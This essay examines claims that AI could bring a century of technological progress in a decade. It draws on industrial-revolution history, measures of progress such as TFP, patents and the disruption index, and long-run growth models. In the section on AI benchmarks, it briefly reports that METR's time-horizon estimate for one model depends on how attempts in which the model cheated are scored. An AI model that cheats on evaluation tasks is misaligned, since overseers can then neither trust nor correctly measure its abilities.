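Crafts argues in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021) that the period was a revolution despite its slow productivity growth, because the lasting change was a new method of invention. This sped up technological progress in the long run but didn't bring fast growth at first.

In his 2020 paper, Crafts draws on the historian Joel Mokyr to explain what was new about the industrial revolution. Earlier waves of invention had tended to fade as inventors ran out of ideas. In Britain, inventors increasingly used simple scientific methods to find out what worked, and they shared the results. Many people could then find the small improvements that made a breakthrough useful.

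Half of the most important patents granted between 1702 and 1841 (the top 0.5%, judged by how often later writers referred to them) had appeared by 1794, but half of all patents in that period came after 1823. Crafts sees the many minor patents that came later as an early sign of the faster TFP growth that began around 1830.

The industrial revolution is a better precedent for the claim about acceleration than for those about magnitude and speed. British TFP growth rose from almost nothing in 1760–1780 to 1.34% a year in 1856–1873, over about a century. In 1800, even an economist with perfect statistics would have had little reason to expect the acceleration that followed.

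Crafts thinks AI could be the basis of another industrial revolution because it may make research more productive. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument relies on the same mechanism, but Crafts doesn't infer from history that it would work within a decade. The British precedent doesn't show how long it would take, because copies of an AI researcher could spread much faster than scientific habits did among mechanics and mill owners.

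### Engels' pause

Average productivity also doesn't show how workers fared. Friedrich Engels, who described the slums of Manchester in the 1840s, accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. In 2009 the economic historian Robert Allen coined the term "Engels' pause" for the early decades of British industrialisation in which output per worker rose while real wages barely did. The episode now often comes up in discussions of AI. Kishtainy (2025), for example, uses it in *A New Industrial Revolution?* to argue that new technology can affect workers very differently over decades than over centuries.

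According to the figures most often quoted from Allen's work, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 and real wages by only 12%. In his estimates, labour's share of national income fell from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while profits' share rose from 26% to 47%. In his model, capital accumulated slowly and was a poor substitute for labour, so wages didn't pick up until the capital stock had caught up with the growing population.

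Bouscasse and colleagues put more weight on population growth. In their model, productivity growth raised wages in the late eighteenth century, but rapid growth in the number of workers pushed them down by about as much. Their explanation doesn't require capitalists to have taken most of the gains. Their disagreement with Allen is partly one of emphasis, since he also called population growth a necessary condition for stagnant wages, but they differ over who benefited from economic growth.

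In his 2020 paper, Crafts disputes the pause itself, starting with the figures for output and wages. He finds that Allen's method, correctly applied, gives a 39% rise in output per worker, and that Allen's own cost-of-living index gives an 18% rise in wages. Two more recent wage series show rises of 35% and 46.5%, which would leave hardly any pause to explain, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

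His main objection concerns how to measure real wages. Dividing pay by the cost of living shows what workers could buy, but finding their share of output requires dividing pay by the price of what the economy produced. The two prices diverged because manufactured exports such as cotton cloth got much cheaper, which lowered the price of output more than the cost of living.

Wages, measured against the price of output, kept up with productivity over the long run. They rose 65% between 1770 and 1850, while output per worker rose 54%. Labour's share of income fell from 61% in 1770 to 56% in 1800, then recovered to 60% by 1860. Profits rose from 17% to 31% of national income, mostly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%.

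Crafts concludes that the industrial revolution is not a good historical example of technology shifting income from workers to owners. In 2021 he repeats that it is not a template for a general-purpose technology seriously harming workers' living standards.

I think he is right about labour's share, at least on the newer data, but this is little comfort about living standards. By 1830, after sixty years of industrialisation, what the average worker could buy had risen by only 14%, while output per worker had risen by 25%. Crafts replies that this was a good result in the circumstances. Population growth had tripled, from 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% between 1770 and 1820, and he estimates that in earlier times the extra people would have cut wages by about a quarter. (Compounding his figures gives nearer a fifth.)

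The population explanation isn't very reassuring about AI either, because AI systems that can do human jobs would add to the supply of labour much as a population boom does. That could push wages down, as it does in Hanson's model.

Averages also hide what happened to particular trades. When machines took over spinning, yarn became cheap and hand-loom weavers were in great demand. Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then power looms spread, and by 1830 the weavers' pay was back to 75 pence. The number of hand-loom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. On farms, threshing machines took away the winter earnings of many labourers, who rioted between 1830 and 1832.

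New work did appear. The share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. But a weaver who lost his livelihood in the 1820s did not necessarily become a clerk in the 1840s.

### How long factory laws took

Richard Arkwright began building his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, and other mill owners soon copied it. Parliament passed its first factory law in 1802, 31 years later. The law limited apprentices in cotton and woollen mills to twelve hours of work a day, but it relied on local magistrates and clergymen to inspect the mills, and many owners ignored it.

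Effective enforcement began with the Factory Act of 1833, 62 years after Cromford. It barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited the hours of older children, and provided four professional inspectors for the whole country. The Act of 1847, 76 years after Cromford, limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day.

If AI made the economic changes of the industrial revolution happen ten times faster, in about a decade, laws would have to come after about three, six and eight years to keep the same relative timing as in Britain. If they took as long as they did then, the first weak law would come two decades after the changes had ended.

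These lags depend on the starting date. In 1771 hardly anyone worked in a factory, so there was little to regulate. The Economics Observatory dates the take-off in productivity to about 1820, only 13 years before the inspectors arrived.

Parliament could act faster than the lags suggest. Textile workers known as Luddites began breaking machines in 1811, and by 1812 Parliament had made machine-breaking a capital offence. It was slower to protect factory workers, largely because many mill owners opposed regulation and the workers couldn't vote. The Factory Acts did nothing for hand-loom weavers, who mostly worked at home or in small workshops and whose pay had collapsed before the first inspectors started work.

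## Can the rate of technological progress be measured?

Technological change "ten times faster" than during Britain's industrialisation could mean growth of anywhere between 3% and 24% a year, depending on whether one counts productivity or output. Comparisons with today's pace are also ambiguous, because there is no agreed unit of technological progress. The usual measures are total factor productivity, patents, citations and lists of inventions, and they give different results even for the past.

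### A tenfold speed-up in three quantities

MacAskill and Moorhouse's "century in a decade" means raising total factor productivity (TFP) growth from 1.25% to about 12.5% a year, which would take TFP from 1 to about 3.5 in ten years. But "ten times faster" could also mean ten times today's absolute yearly gain. TFP now gains 0.0125 a year, so ten times that gain would add 1.25 over a decade and bring TFP to 2.25. At 1.25% growth, TFP would take about 65 years to reach that level, so this kind of tenfold speedup would fit less than a century of progress into the decade.

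The gap is far wider for things that improve quickly. Nautilus describes Moore's law as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every 18 to 24 months. The table assumes two years. It also includes the efficiency of lighting, which rose about 900-fold between 1800 and 1992, or by 3.5% a year, according to AIER, an American think tank. The last three columns show each quantity after ten years as a multiple of its starting level.

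| Quantity | Normal growth | Normal decade | Ten times today's yearly gain | Ten times the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 1.25% a year | 1.13 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| Lighting efficiency | 3.5% a year | 1.4 | 4.5 | 31 |
| Transistors per chip | Doubles every two years | 32 | 42 | 1,100 trillion |

For transistors, ten times today's yearly gain hardly improves on the existing trend. Ten times the growth rate would mean a doubling every ten weeks, and the final chip would have more transistors than atoms. (So would a chip after a normal century of Moore's law, which therefore has to slow down with or without AI.)

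Fields progress at different rates, so measuring all of technology with one figure requires deciding how much each field counts. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a century's progress could happen in a decade even if medicine stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and similar fields advanced enough. TFP would not necessarily reflect this, because it weights industries roughly by size, and a theorem adds nothing to TFP until someone uses it to produce something. In a footnote, they accept that TFP growth doesn't follow directly from the average pace of different fields, because an industry can shrink as it becomes more productive.

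### The price of light

Statisticians calculate an economy's real output by dividing what people spend by a price index. If the index overstates inflation, they underestimate both output and TFP. The economist William Nordhaus used the history of lighting to estimate how large this error can be.

BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes Nordhaus's experiments in the 1990s. He burned 9 kg of wood beside a light meter and got three hours of dim, flickering light. He also filled a Roman lamp with sesame oil, and an eggcupful burned all day, more brightly than the wood. These measurements let him compare the cost of 1,000 lumen-hours of light across history. A modern bulb gives off about that much in 54 minutes.

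Prehistoric people had to work around 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, to get that much light, according to Nordhaus's estimates as reported by the advocacy site HumanProgress. It took 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900, and 0.00012 hours, or less than half a second, in 1992.

Price indices missed most of the fall in the cost of lighting. An index that follows the price of candles and then the price of bulbs can record every change in both prices and still leave out the saving from replacing candles with bulbs. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus found that conventional indices had overstated the rise in lighting prices since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600, an error of 3.5 to 4 percentage points a year.

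An error of this size in one small item hardly affects TFP. If lighting makes up 1% of spending, correcting it adds less than 0.04 percentage points to annual growth. If goods making up a third of spending had the same error, true TFP growth would be more than a percentage point higher, or roughly double the 1.25% baseline. It is hard to find out how common such errors are because most goods, such as telephones and antibiotics, have no unit like the lumen that stays the same through every change of technology.

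Measuring progress by physical quantities instead can overstate it. *Seven centuries of energy services*, a study of lighting in the United Kingdom, finds that light use per person rose 6,500-fold between 1800 and 2000, while GDP per person rose 15-fold. Households value the first hour of light after dark far more than the six-thousandth, so people did not benefit 6,500 times as much.

The rate of progress in lighting also depends on the unit. Efficiency grew by 3.5% a year, but the amount of light an hour's work could buy grew by 5.7% a year, partly because wages rose. This second rate increased by a factor of about 2.6, from 3.3% in the nineteenth century to 8.5% in the twentieth, and it took two centuries of records to establish that.

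### Breakthroughs in the text of patents

Patents are a more direct record of invention, but a simple count gives the telephone the same weight as a new lamp cover. Economists therefore often weight patents by how many later patents cite them. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) shows that citations can be a very poor measure of a patent's importance. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent of 1876 had received only 10 recorded citations by 2018, the first of them in 1956. A patent on a method of swinging on a swing, issued in 2002 to a five-year-old boy, had received 11.

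Kelly and colleagues used the wording of patents instead. They compared more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010, giving a shared term more weight if few earlier patents had used it. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for a motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", so later patents that use the phrase look closely related to his. They count a patent as important if it differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones:

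importance = similarity to patents of the next 10 years / similarity to patents of the previous 5 years

They then subtract each year's average score from the scores of that year's patents. Patents in the top 10% after this adjustment count as breakthroughs, and the index is the number of breakthroughs per person.

The index is high in the 1870s (telephone and electric light), from 1920 to 1935 (plastics and other chemicals) and from 1985 onwards (computing, genetics and telecommunications). When it rises by one standard deviation, productivity grows 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year faster over the next decade. To check their scores, Kelly and colleagues collected about 250 famous patents from online lists. On average, these ranked above 74% of all patents by score and 54% by citations. But the patents for pasteurisation and Morse code scored in the bottom 20%.

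This index would be slow to show a tenfold speed-up because it needs ten years of later patents. Kelly and colleagues also calculate scores over one and five years, which would shorten the wait. A more serious problem is that the index subtracts each year's average, which could remove part of the speed-up. This is meant to cancel out changes in language and scan quality, but it would also cancel out a general rise in the importance of patents. The index would then rise only if there were more patents, or more that stood out from others of the same year.

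Changing how texts are compared can reverse the measured trend. In *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026) used over 11 million American patents from 1836 to 2023 to measure how similar patents from the same period were to one another. Similarity rose by 1.5 standard deviations when they weighted words by rarity, but fell by 1.5 when they used a newer neural language model.

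They had good reasons to prefer the neural model. It was much better at recognising pairs of patents in which, according to examiners, two inventors had claimed the same invention, and it agreed more closely with human judgements and patent classifications. Such rival claims have also become over 98% less frequent since the nineteenth century, when Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day. We would expect this decline if inventions had become less alike.

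This doesn't refute Kelly and colleagues' index, which compares patents across time and adjusts for the year of issue. Ganguli and colleagues accept that breakthroughs have increased, and try to reconcile this with the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. But Kelly and colleagues also weight words by rarity, so it would be worth repeating their calculation with a neural model before relying on the size of any peak.

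### The dispute over disruption

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology had become much less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. According to *The Economist*, they analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and their finding came up in congressional hearings and White House speeches.

Their measure, the CD index, runs from −1 for work that consolidates a field to 1 for work that disrupts it. The idea is that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors obsolete, so later authors cite it without citing the papers it was based on. In its simplified form, the formula is:

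CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only its references. If *F* is 6, *B* is 2 and *R* is 2, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Park and colleagues counted citations over five years.

If a database is missing the paper's list of references, all eight papers that cite it appear to cite none of its predecessors, and the other two drop out of the count. The score becomes 8/8, or 1, the highest possible.

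Vincent Holst and colleagues argue that errors like this produced most of the decline. In a comment that Nature published on 12 August 2026, they reported that Park and colleagues' data included about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of 1, mostly because they appeared to have no references. Holst's team checked a hundred of each and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Such errors are more common for older work, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, quotes a co-author as saying that "almost the entire decline" disappears after correction. The comment's title is more cautious, saying only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline.

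Park and colleagues replied in the same issue. They had already objected, in Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, that the sampled papers came from a free database with unusually poor records. The database they had mainly used contained 48 of these papers and properly recorded the references of 45. When they ran the critics' statistical model, which adjusts for works without references, the predicted score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That is almost the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). INSEAD, the business school where Park works, adds that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample are items such as editorials, obituaries and children's books rather than research.

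The size of the decline for papers therefore remains unsettled. The case against a decline is stronger for patents. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, found that Park and colleagues had left out citations to patents published before 1976. One patent from 1980 cites 13 earlier patents, all from 1958 to 1974, and so appeared to cite none. When Macher and colleagues restored the missing citations, the average score for 1980 fell from 0.39 to 0.09 while the score for 2010 stayed at 0.05, which means the cut-off accounts for 88% of the reported decline.

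The timing of the decline fits this explanation. *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, a 2021 preprint of Park and colleagues' paper, reports that scores fell fastest in the early years and that patents began to level off between 2000 and 2005. Patent scores still fall by 0.155 in Park and colleagues' model after it adjusts for patents with no recorded references, but this adjustment doesn't correct the scores of patents that are missing only some of their references. Macher and colleagues also find that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially since 2008.

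Growth in publishing may also lower the scores. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that the scores are sensitive to the rising number of citations. When there is more work to cite, later authors are more likely to cite some of a paper's predecessors. Alexander Petersen and colleagues reanalysed the data to account for this and found that disruptiveness may have increased between 2005 and 2015.

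INSEAD points to more than 100 other studies that found a decline, some of which don't use citations. But many studies can repeat the same error if they share a database or a measure. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) inventories this research and includes a 2017 study of American patents by Funk and Jason Owen-Smith, who developed the CD index.

Even with perfect data, the average disruption score wouldn't measure the rate of progress. If the share of disruptive papers halved while the number of papers grew tenfold, there would be five times as many disruptive papers. Steady improvement also tends to score low because it builds on earlier work. Chip density could double every two years through research that the index classes as consolidating.

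### Who chooses the inventions

Listing major inventions is a way to gauge progress without a formula, but someone has to choose what goes on the list. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list for the past century includes penicillin, jet aircraft and the internet, but also game theory, existentialism and the spread of fascism. They use "technological progress" in a broad sense that covers scientific and other intellectual advances. Someone interested only in machines and medicines would write a much shorter list. Neither list would provide a way to compare the importance of its items, such as penicillin and the internet.

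Memory also affects which inventions people choose to list. Oi (1996), in *The Welfare Implications of Invention*, observes that people remember the novelties that survived and forget failures such as flavoured ketchup. Nobody yet knows which novelties of the most recent decades will survive, so a list written today may leave out inventions whose importance isn't yet obvious and include others that will soon be forgotten. Kelly and colleagues' check against 250 famous patents has the same weakness, because it tests whether their scores agree with current opinion about what was important.

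### What AI benchmarks measure

Progress in AI itself can be measured more precisely. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. The trend MacAskill and Moorhouse cited in early 2025, a doubling about every seven months, came from METR's work.

In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. That gap equals 32 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every seven months. It equals 19 months at the doubling time of 4.2 months that the UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 for a stricter measure based on 80% success.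 METR had warned in May that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so only the lowest figure is within the reliable range.

Better tests could narrow this range, but time horizons still wouldn't measure the rate of technological progress. A laboratory using a model that can complete ten-hour tasks doesn't make discoveries ten times faster than a laboratory using a model limited to one-hour tasks.

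Epoch AI's capability index, which has been rising by 14 points a year, has the same limitation. Nobody knows how many points correspond to a year of progress in medicine or materials. The spacing of the points is also partly conventional. If Epoch AI stretched the top of the scale, every model would keep its rank, but recent progress would look faster. AI laboratories' figures on how much of their own research AI performs measure an input to technology, so they don't help either. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, ten million times the research effort produces only about three centuries of progress.

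### Claims that could turn out false

People who expect a century of technological progress in a decade can answer many of these objections by stating the claim more precisely. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure progress in years along a baseline path of 1.25% annual TFP growth, so reaching 2.25 times the starting level of TFP counts as 65 years of progress, and reaching 3.5 times counts as a century.

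The answer still depends on the assumed growth path. In one footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse use 1.5% annual growth instead, at which TFP grows 4.4-fold in a century and a 3.5-fold increase counts as only about 84 years of progress. But anyone can fix the baseline in advance using good modern data. Data for the industrial revolution are poorer, with estimates of British TFP growth in 1800–1830 ranging from 0.19% to 0.54%.

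Rough measures are also good enough to detect a very large change. Growth of 12.5% a year is more than eleven percentage points above the baseline. That gap is about three times the error Nordhaus found in lighting, where technology changed far more than in most industries. If measured TFP grew that fast for ten years, it would be hard to attribute the result to faulty price indices. A doubling of the rate to 2.5% would be much harder to distinguish from such errors or from an ordinary boom.

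Slow TFP growth would be weaker evidence against a speed-up. Rapid progress would bring many new products that have no earlier price for comparison, so TFP would probably understate progress more than usual. Firms might also take years to adopt new inventions. The TFP version of the claim is properly testable only if its supporters say beforehand how much progress they expect TFP to miss and how long they expect adoption to take. Otherwise they could explain away almost any low figure.

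A list of dated inventions is a better test of invention itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events since 1925 happening ten times as fast, with the first nonstop flight across the Pacific in late 1925 and the moon landing in mid-1929. A forward-looking version would need experts in many fields to write down which inventions they expect by 2050, 2075 and 2125 without advanced AI. Others could then check how many of these existed ten years after AI matched human researchers. The experts should include people who doubt that AI will speed things up, since whoever writes the list can make the test easy or hard to pass. Their dates might be wrong even for a world without advanced AI, so it would help to check how accurate similar forecasts have been.

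Hassabis's prediction of ten times the industrial revolution at ten times the speed isn't testable as it stands, because he gives no unit. Claims about single fields are much easier to check. Battery costs and solar cell efficiency have physical units and long records, so new data could disprove a forecast that either will improve ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect mathematics and computational biology to speed up more than particle physics and drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. Observers could test that pattern without an agreed measure of overall technological progress. But they would have to choose the fields in advance, because they could always find a few that had recently sped up.

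## Can past changes in growth be extrapolated?

Some writers see economic history as evidence that growth will accelerate again. World output has grown faster and faster over the past ten thousand years, with the sharpest changes after people took up farming and then industry. Forecasters who extend this pattern expect growth to jump again, or even to rise without limit. Their forecasts depend heavily on which curve they fit to the past and on how much anyone knows about ancient output.

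### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) covers the longest history. For the May 2000 revision, Hanson took economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates of world output and replaced the oldest with newer figures for prehistoric population. In the resulting 54 data points, which span two million years, he found three periods of roughly exponential growth, which he called modes.

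| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

The last row looks odd, because the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. His model lets the old and new modes mix:

output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

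Here *x* is what the old mode would produce, *y* is what the new mode would produce, and *a* sets how suddenly the new mode takes over. If *a* is 1, the total is their sum. A higher value makes the change more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very slow. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, but only 0.094 for industry, which worked alongside farming. He therefore thought the industrial mode was still building up to its full speed.

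Hanson guessed how fast the economy would grow in the next mode by assuming that it would speed growth up about as much as earlier modes had. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by the earlier speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, output would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year. His separate model of an economy run by machine workers gives a doubling time of 18 months.

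Hanson's estimate of about two weeks depends heavily on how he combined the modes. When he added exponential curves, he needed a fourth one, with a doubling time of 58 years, between farming and industry. The jumps on either side of it are much smaller, and the next doubling time could then be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), an early announcement of the work, gave a range of one month to four years. By December 2000, Hanson expected a doubling time measured in days.

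The date of the next mode is even less certain. If each mode multiplies world output by about as much as the one before, Hanson's preferred model puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Counting growth in a slightly different way gives a date between 2067 and 2120. Hanson also tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred model predicted only 22-fold.

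### Kremer on population and ideas

Hanson's modes describe a pattern without explaining much of it. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism. Before modern times, most people lived near subsistence, so better technology led to larger populations rather than richer ones. Larger populations had more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a plot of land. The new ideas raised output, which supported more people, who then had still more ideas.

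The wage equation that Bouscasse and colleagues used for England shows how this produces hyperbolic growth. If the wage always returns to subsistence, the number of workers must rise in proportion to *A*^(1/α), where *A* is technology and α again measures how much crowding on the land lowers wages. Population therefore grows 1/α times as fast as technology. If twice as many people improve technology twice as fast, and ideas don't get harder to find, then doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

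Kremer fitted this kind of equation to population estimates going back a million years. According to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), he found that the growth rate rose in proportion to population to the power of 1.22, so each doubling of the population made it grow about 2.3 times as fast.

In 1960, a group led by the scientist Heinz von Foerster noticed that such a curve reaches infinity on a definite date. They calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1% a year.

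### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to world output instead of population. His model is roughly:

growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*^*B* + δ + random shock

Here *y* is world output. The first term is growth from reinvesting output, scaled by the constant *s*, and it gets stronger as the economy gets larger if *B* is above zero. δ represents steady outside influences such as depreciation. Growth is exponential on average if *B* is zero, but with any positive *B* the curve reaches infinity in finite time.

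Roodman's main technical contribution is to model random shocks, each of which changes the starting point for all later growth. For example, an epidemic that delays an invention by several centuries also delays everything that depends on it. Kremer's method allowed for an error in each observation, but did not fully account for how a shock in one decade would affect growth in later decades.

Using figures back to 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises its growth rate by 46%. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson reports that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043. The probability that output never explodes is about 10^−69 if the model is correct, but the chance that some other equation describes the world better is much larger than that.

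Roodman knows that infinite output is physically impossible. He suggests reading the result as a sign either that output could rise enormously, probably because of AI, or that growth could destroy something it depends on and collapse. He also argues that economists have less reason than they think to treat steady growth as normal. If output feeds back into technology, population and capital, growth usually either speeds up or dies away. He simulated two economies that started with almost the same resources, 0.03117 and 0.03107 units of everything except people. The first exploded around 1800, and the second never escaped poverty.

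### What the ancient figures can support

Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) claims that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have plotted the falling doubling times of world output and predicted that it would become infinite around the early twenty-first century. But nobody in ancient Egypt had figures for world output, and those on modern graphs are reconstructions.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, concludes that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to derive from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Estimates of output are no better. DeLong worked out early incomes from population growth by assuming a simple relation between the two, so his early output figures are largely population figures in another form. In *The Practice & Scope of Economic History* (2026),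 he introduces long-run figures to his students as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

Garfinkel compared smooth hyperbolic growth with a single jump in growth rates in the centuries around the industrial revolution, and found that the single jump fit the data at least as well. He also estimated the exponent in Kremer's equation from population data up to 1700 and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. An exponent of zero would mean ordinary exponential growth, so the figures don't rule that out. They would rule out Kremer's value of 1.22 if they were reliable, but Garfinkel doubts that they are.

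Sparse data can't settle whether past changes in growth can be extrapolated. Suppose, as an invented example, that historians have output figures for only five dates, the last of them 1875. One candidate curve is hyperbolic, with output equal to 2,000/(2,000 − year). On another, output doubles every 750 years until 1500 and every 187.5 years after that.

| Year | Hyperbolic curve | Curve with one jump |
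|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1000 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1500 | 4 | 4 |
| 1750 | 8 | 10 |
| 1875 | 16 | 16 |
| 1950 | 40 | 21 |
| 1990 | 200 | 24 |
| 2000 | Infinite | 25 |

Up to 1875, the curves never differ by more than about a quarter. Estimates of the world's population in the year 1 could easily be wrong by half or more, so historians couldn't tell which curve was right. By 1990 the hyperbolic curve is eight times as high as the other, and in 2000 it becomes infinite.

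In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were very poor, but thought that discarding them only made the question more open. A model with separate jumps also has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. And the growth rate kept rising after 1500, whereas a single jump to a new constant rate would have produced steady growth. Hanson's simple sum needed its extra 58-year mode for much the same reason.

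Garfinkel replied that the change from farming to industry could have taken several centuries without being part of a much older trend. Potatoes and maize from the Americas probably caused much of the population growth after 1500, and that exchange of crops could happen only once. He also found it plausible that farming and industrial societies grew for different reasons. Farmers cleared land and bred better crops, while industrial economies had fossil fuels and organised research. He considered the two accounts about equally plausible.

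Roodman thinks Garfinkel's argument focuses too narrowly on growth rates that rise in exact proportion to output (a *B* of 1), because a *B* of 0.55 also leads to infinite output. But he concedes that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, the model gave only about a 10% chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820.

If past growth sped up in separate jumps, there are very few to learn from. Hanson counted the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, but only the shifts to farming and to industry were changes in economic growth. With just two speed-ups, nobody can say much about how large jumps usually are, how far apart they usually come, or even whether there will be a third. DeLong, whose figures Hanson used, has endorsed the view that "The Singularity Is in Our Past", in the long nineteenth century.

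The number of jumps also depends on the model. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, rather than a constant percentage, until something increases the yearly amount. He finds that this happened around 1650, 1830 and 1930. So past growth could be one smooth curve, a sequence of exponential modes, or a series of straight lines that get steeper every century or two.

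### Falling fertility and the missing acceleration

Recent figures are much more reliable than ancient ones, and they show no acceleration. According to Roodman, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Hanson's preferred model implies about 2.7-fold growth over those years, and his simple sum implies 2.4-fold. For Roodman's curve to reach infinity by 2047 without the random shocks, growth in 2019 would have had to be about 6.5% a year. In the leading economies, income per person has grown at much the same rate for well over a century.

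The main explanation from people who still expect an acceleration is that people began having fewer children as countries became richer. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half by 2015–2020. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. More output no longer led to more people, so the feedback in Kremer's mechanism stopped.

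Davidson argues that this explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed it. Because ideas get harder to find, even steady progress needs more and more researchers. While higher output led to a larger population, both population and technology could grow faster and faster. Once higher output stopped having this effect, the number of researchers grew at a more ordinary rate, and so did technology. On this account, the lack of acceleration since about 1880 isn't surprising.

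A critic could say that no special explanation is needed. One comment on Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argues that models of early growth naturally stop working at some point, and that Kremer adjusted his model to allow for falling fertility. But Davidson's explanation implies that AI workers would restore the feedback if people could use extra output to build more of them, as the growth models described earlier assume.

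If the feedback broke, researchers can't use the old curve to predict when growth will accelerate again, and Roodman's 2047 has no special significance. The date of any new acceleration would depend on when AI could replace human researchers and other workers, and its size on how cheaply people could build AI workers and how quickly ideas got harder to find. Researchers can study these things without knowing the world's population in 400 BC. The ancient data would matter only as evidence that the feedback once worked, and *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, calls their fit with the accelerating pattern reasonable but ambiguous.

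Even if technology and population reinforce each other, growth won't necessarily accelerate. In the simple wage model, doubling technology multiplies the population by 2^(1/α), and multiplies research effort by the same factor if research rises in proportion to population. But doubling technology also makes ideas harder to find by a factor of 2^β, so growth speeds up only if 1/α is greater than β. Roodman reworked Bloom and colleagues' American data to measure research by spending, and got a β of about 4. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated an α of 0.7 for medieval England, which makes 1/α about 1.4. With those numbers, population growth would not have been enough to make technology accelerate.

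Garfinkel similarly found that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if an important parameter is estimated from more recent data. The American figures only start in the 1930s, so ideas may have become harder to find more slowly before then. But the same equation gives a different result for an economy that depends less on land. In Roodman's illustration, natural resources have a weight (α) of 0.1, so 1/α is 10 and growth accelerates easily. A low weight suits a modern economy better than a medieval one. The feedback from AI workers could therefore be stronger than the feedback from growing farming populations ever was, and the case for it doesn't depend on evidence of hyperbolic growth in ancient history.

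### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

One can also look for signs of an approaching acceleration in modern data. Nordhaus (2017) did this in a draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, using US data up to about 2015. He defined a singularity as a point at which better computers and AI cause economic growth to rise without limit, and for practical purposes he counted growth of more than 20% a year as one.

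His argument depends on how easily firms can replace labour and other inputs with information capital (computers, software and similar equipment). Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, and firms respond by using 1.25% more computing per worker, the elasticity is 1.25. If the elasticity is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, so the economy depends increasingly on its fastest-improving part. If it is below 1, spending shifts towards labour, and even very rapid progress in computing eventually makes little difference to growth.

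In Nordhaus's example, the labour force is constant, information capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Nearly all income goes to the owners of capital by then, but wages also grow extremely fast, because output grows much faster than workers' share of it shrinks.

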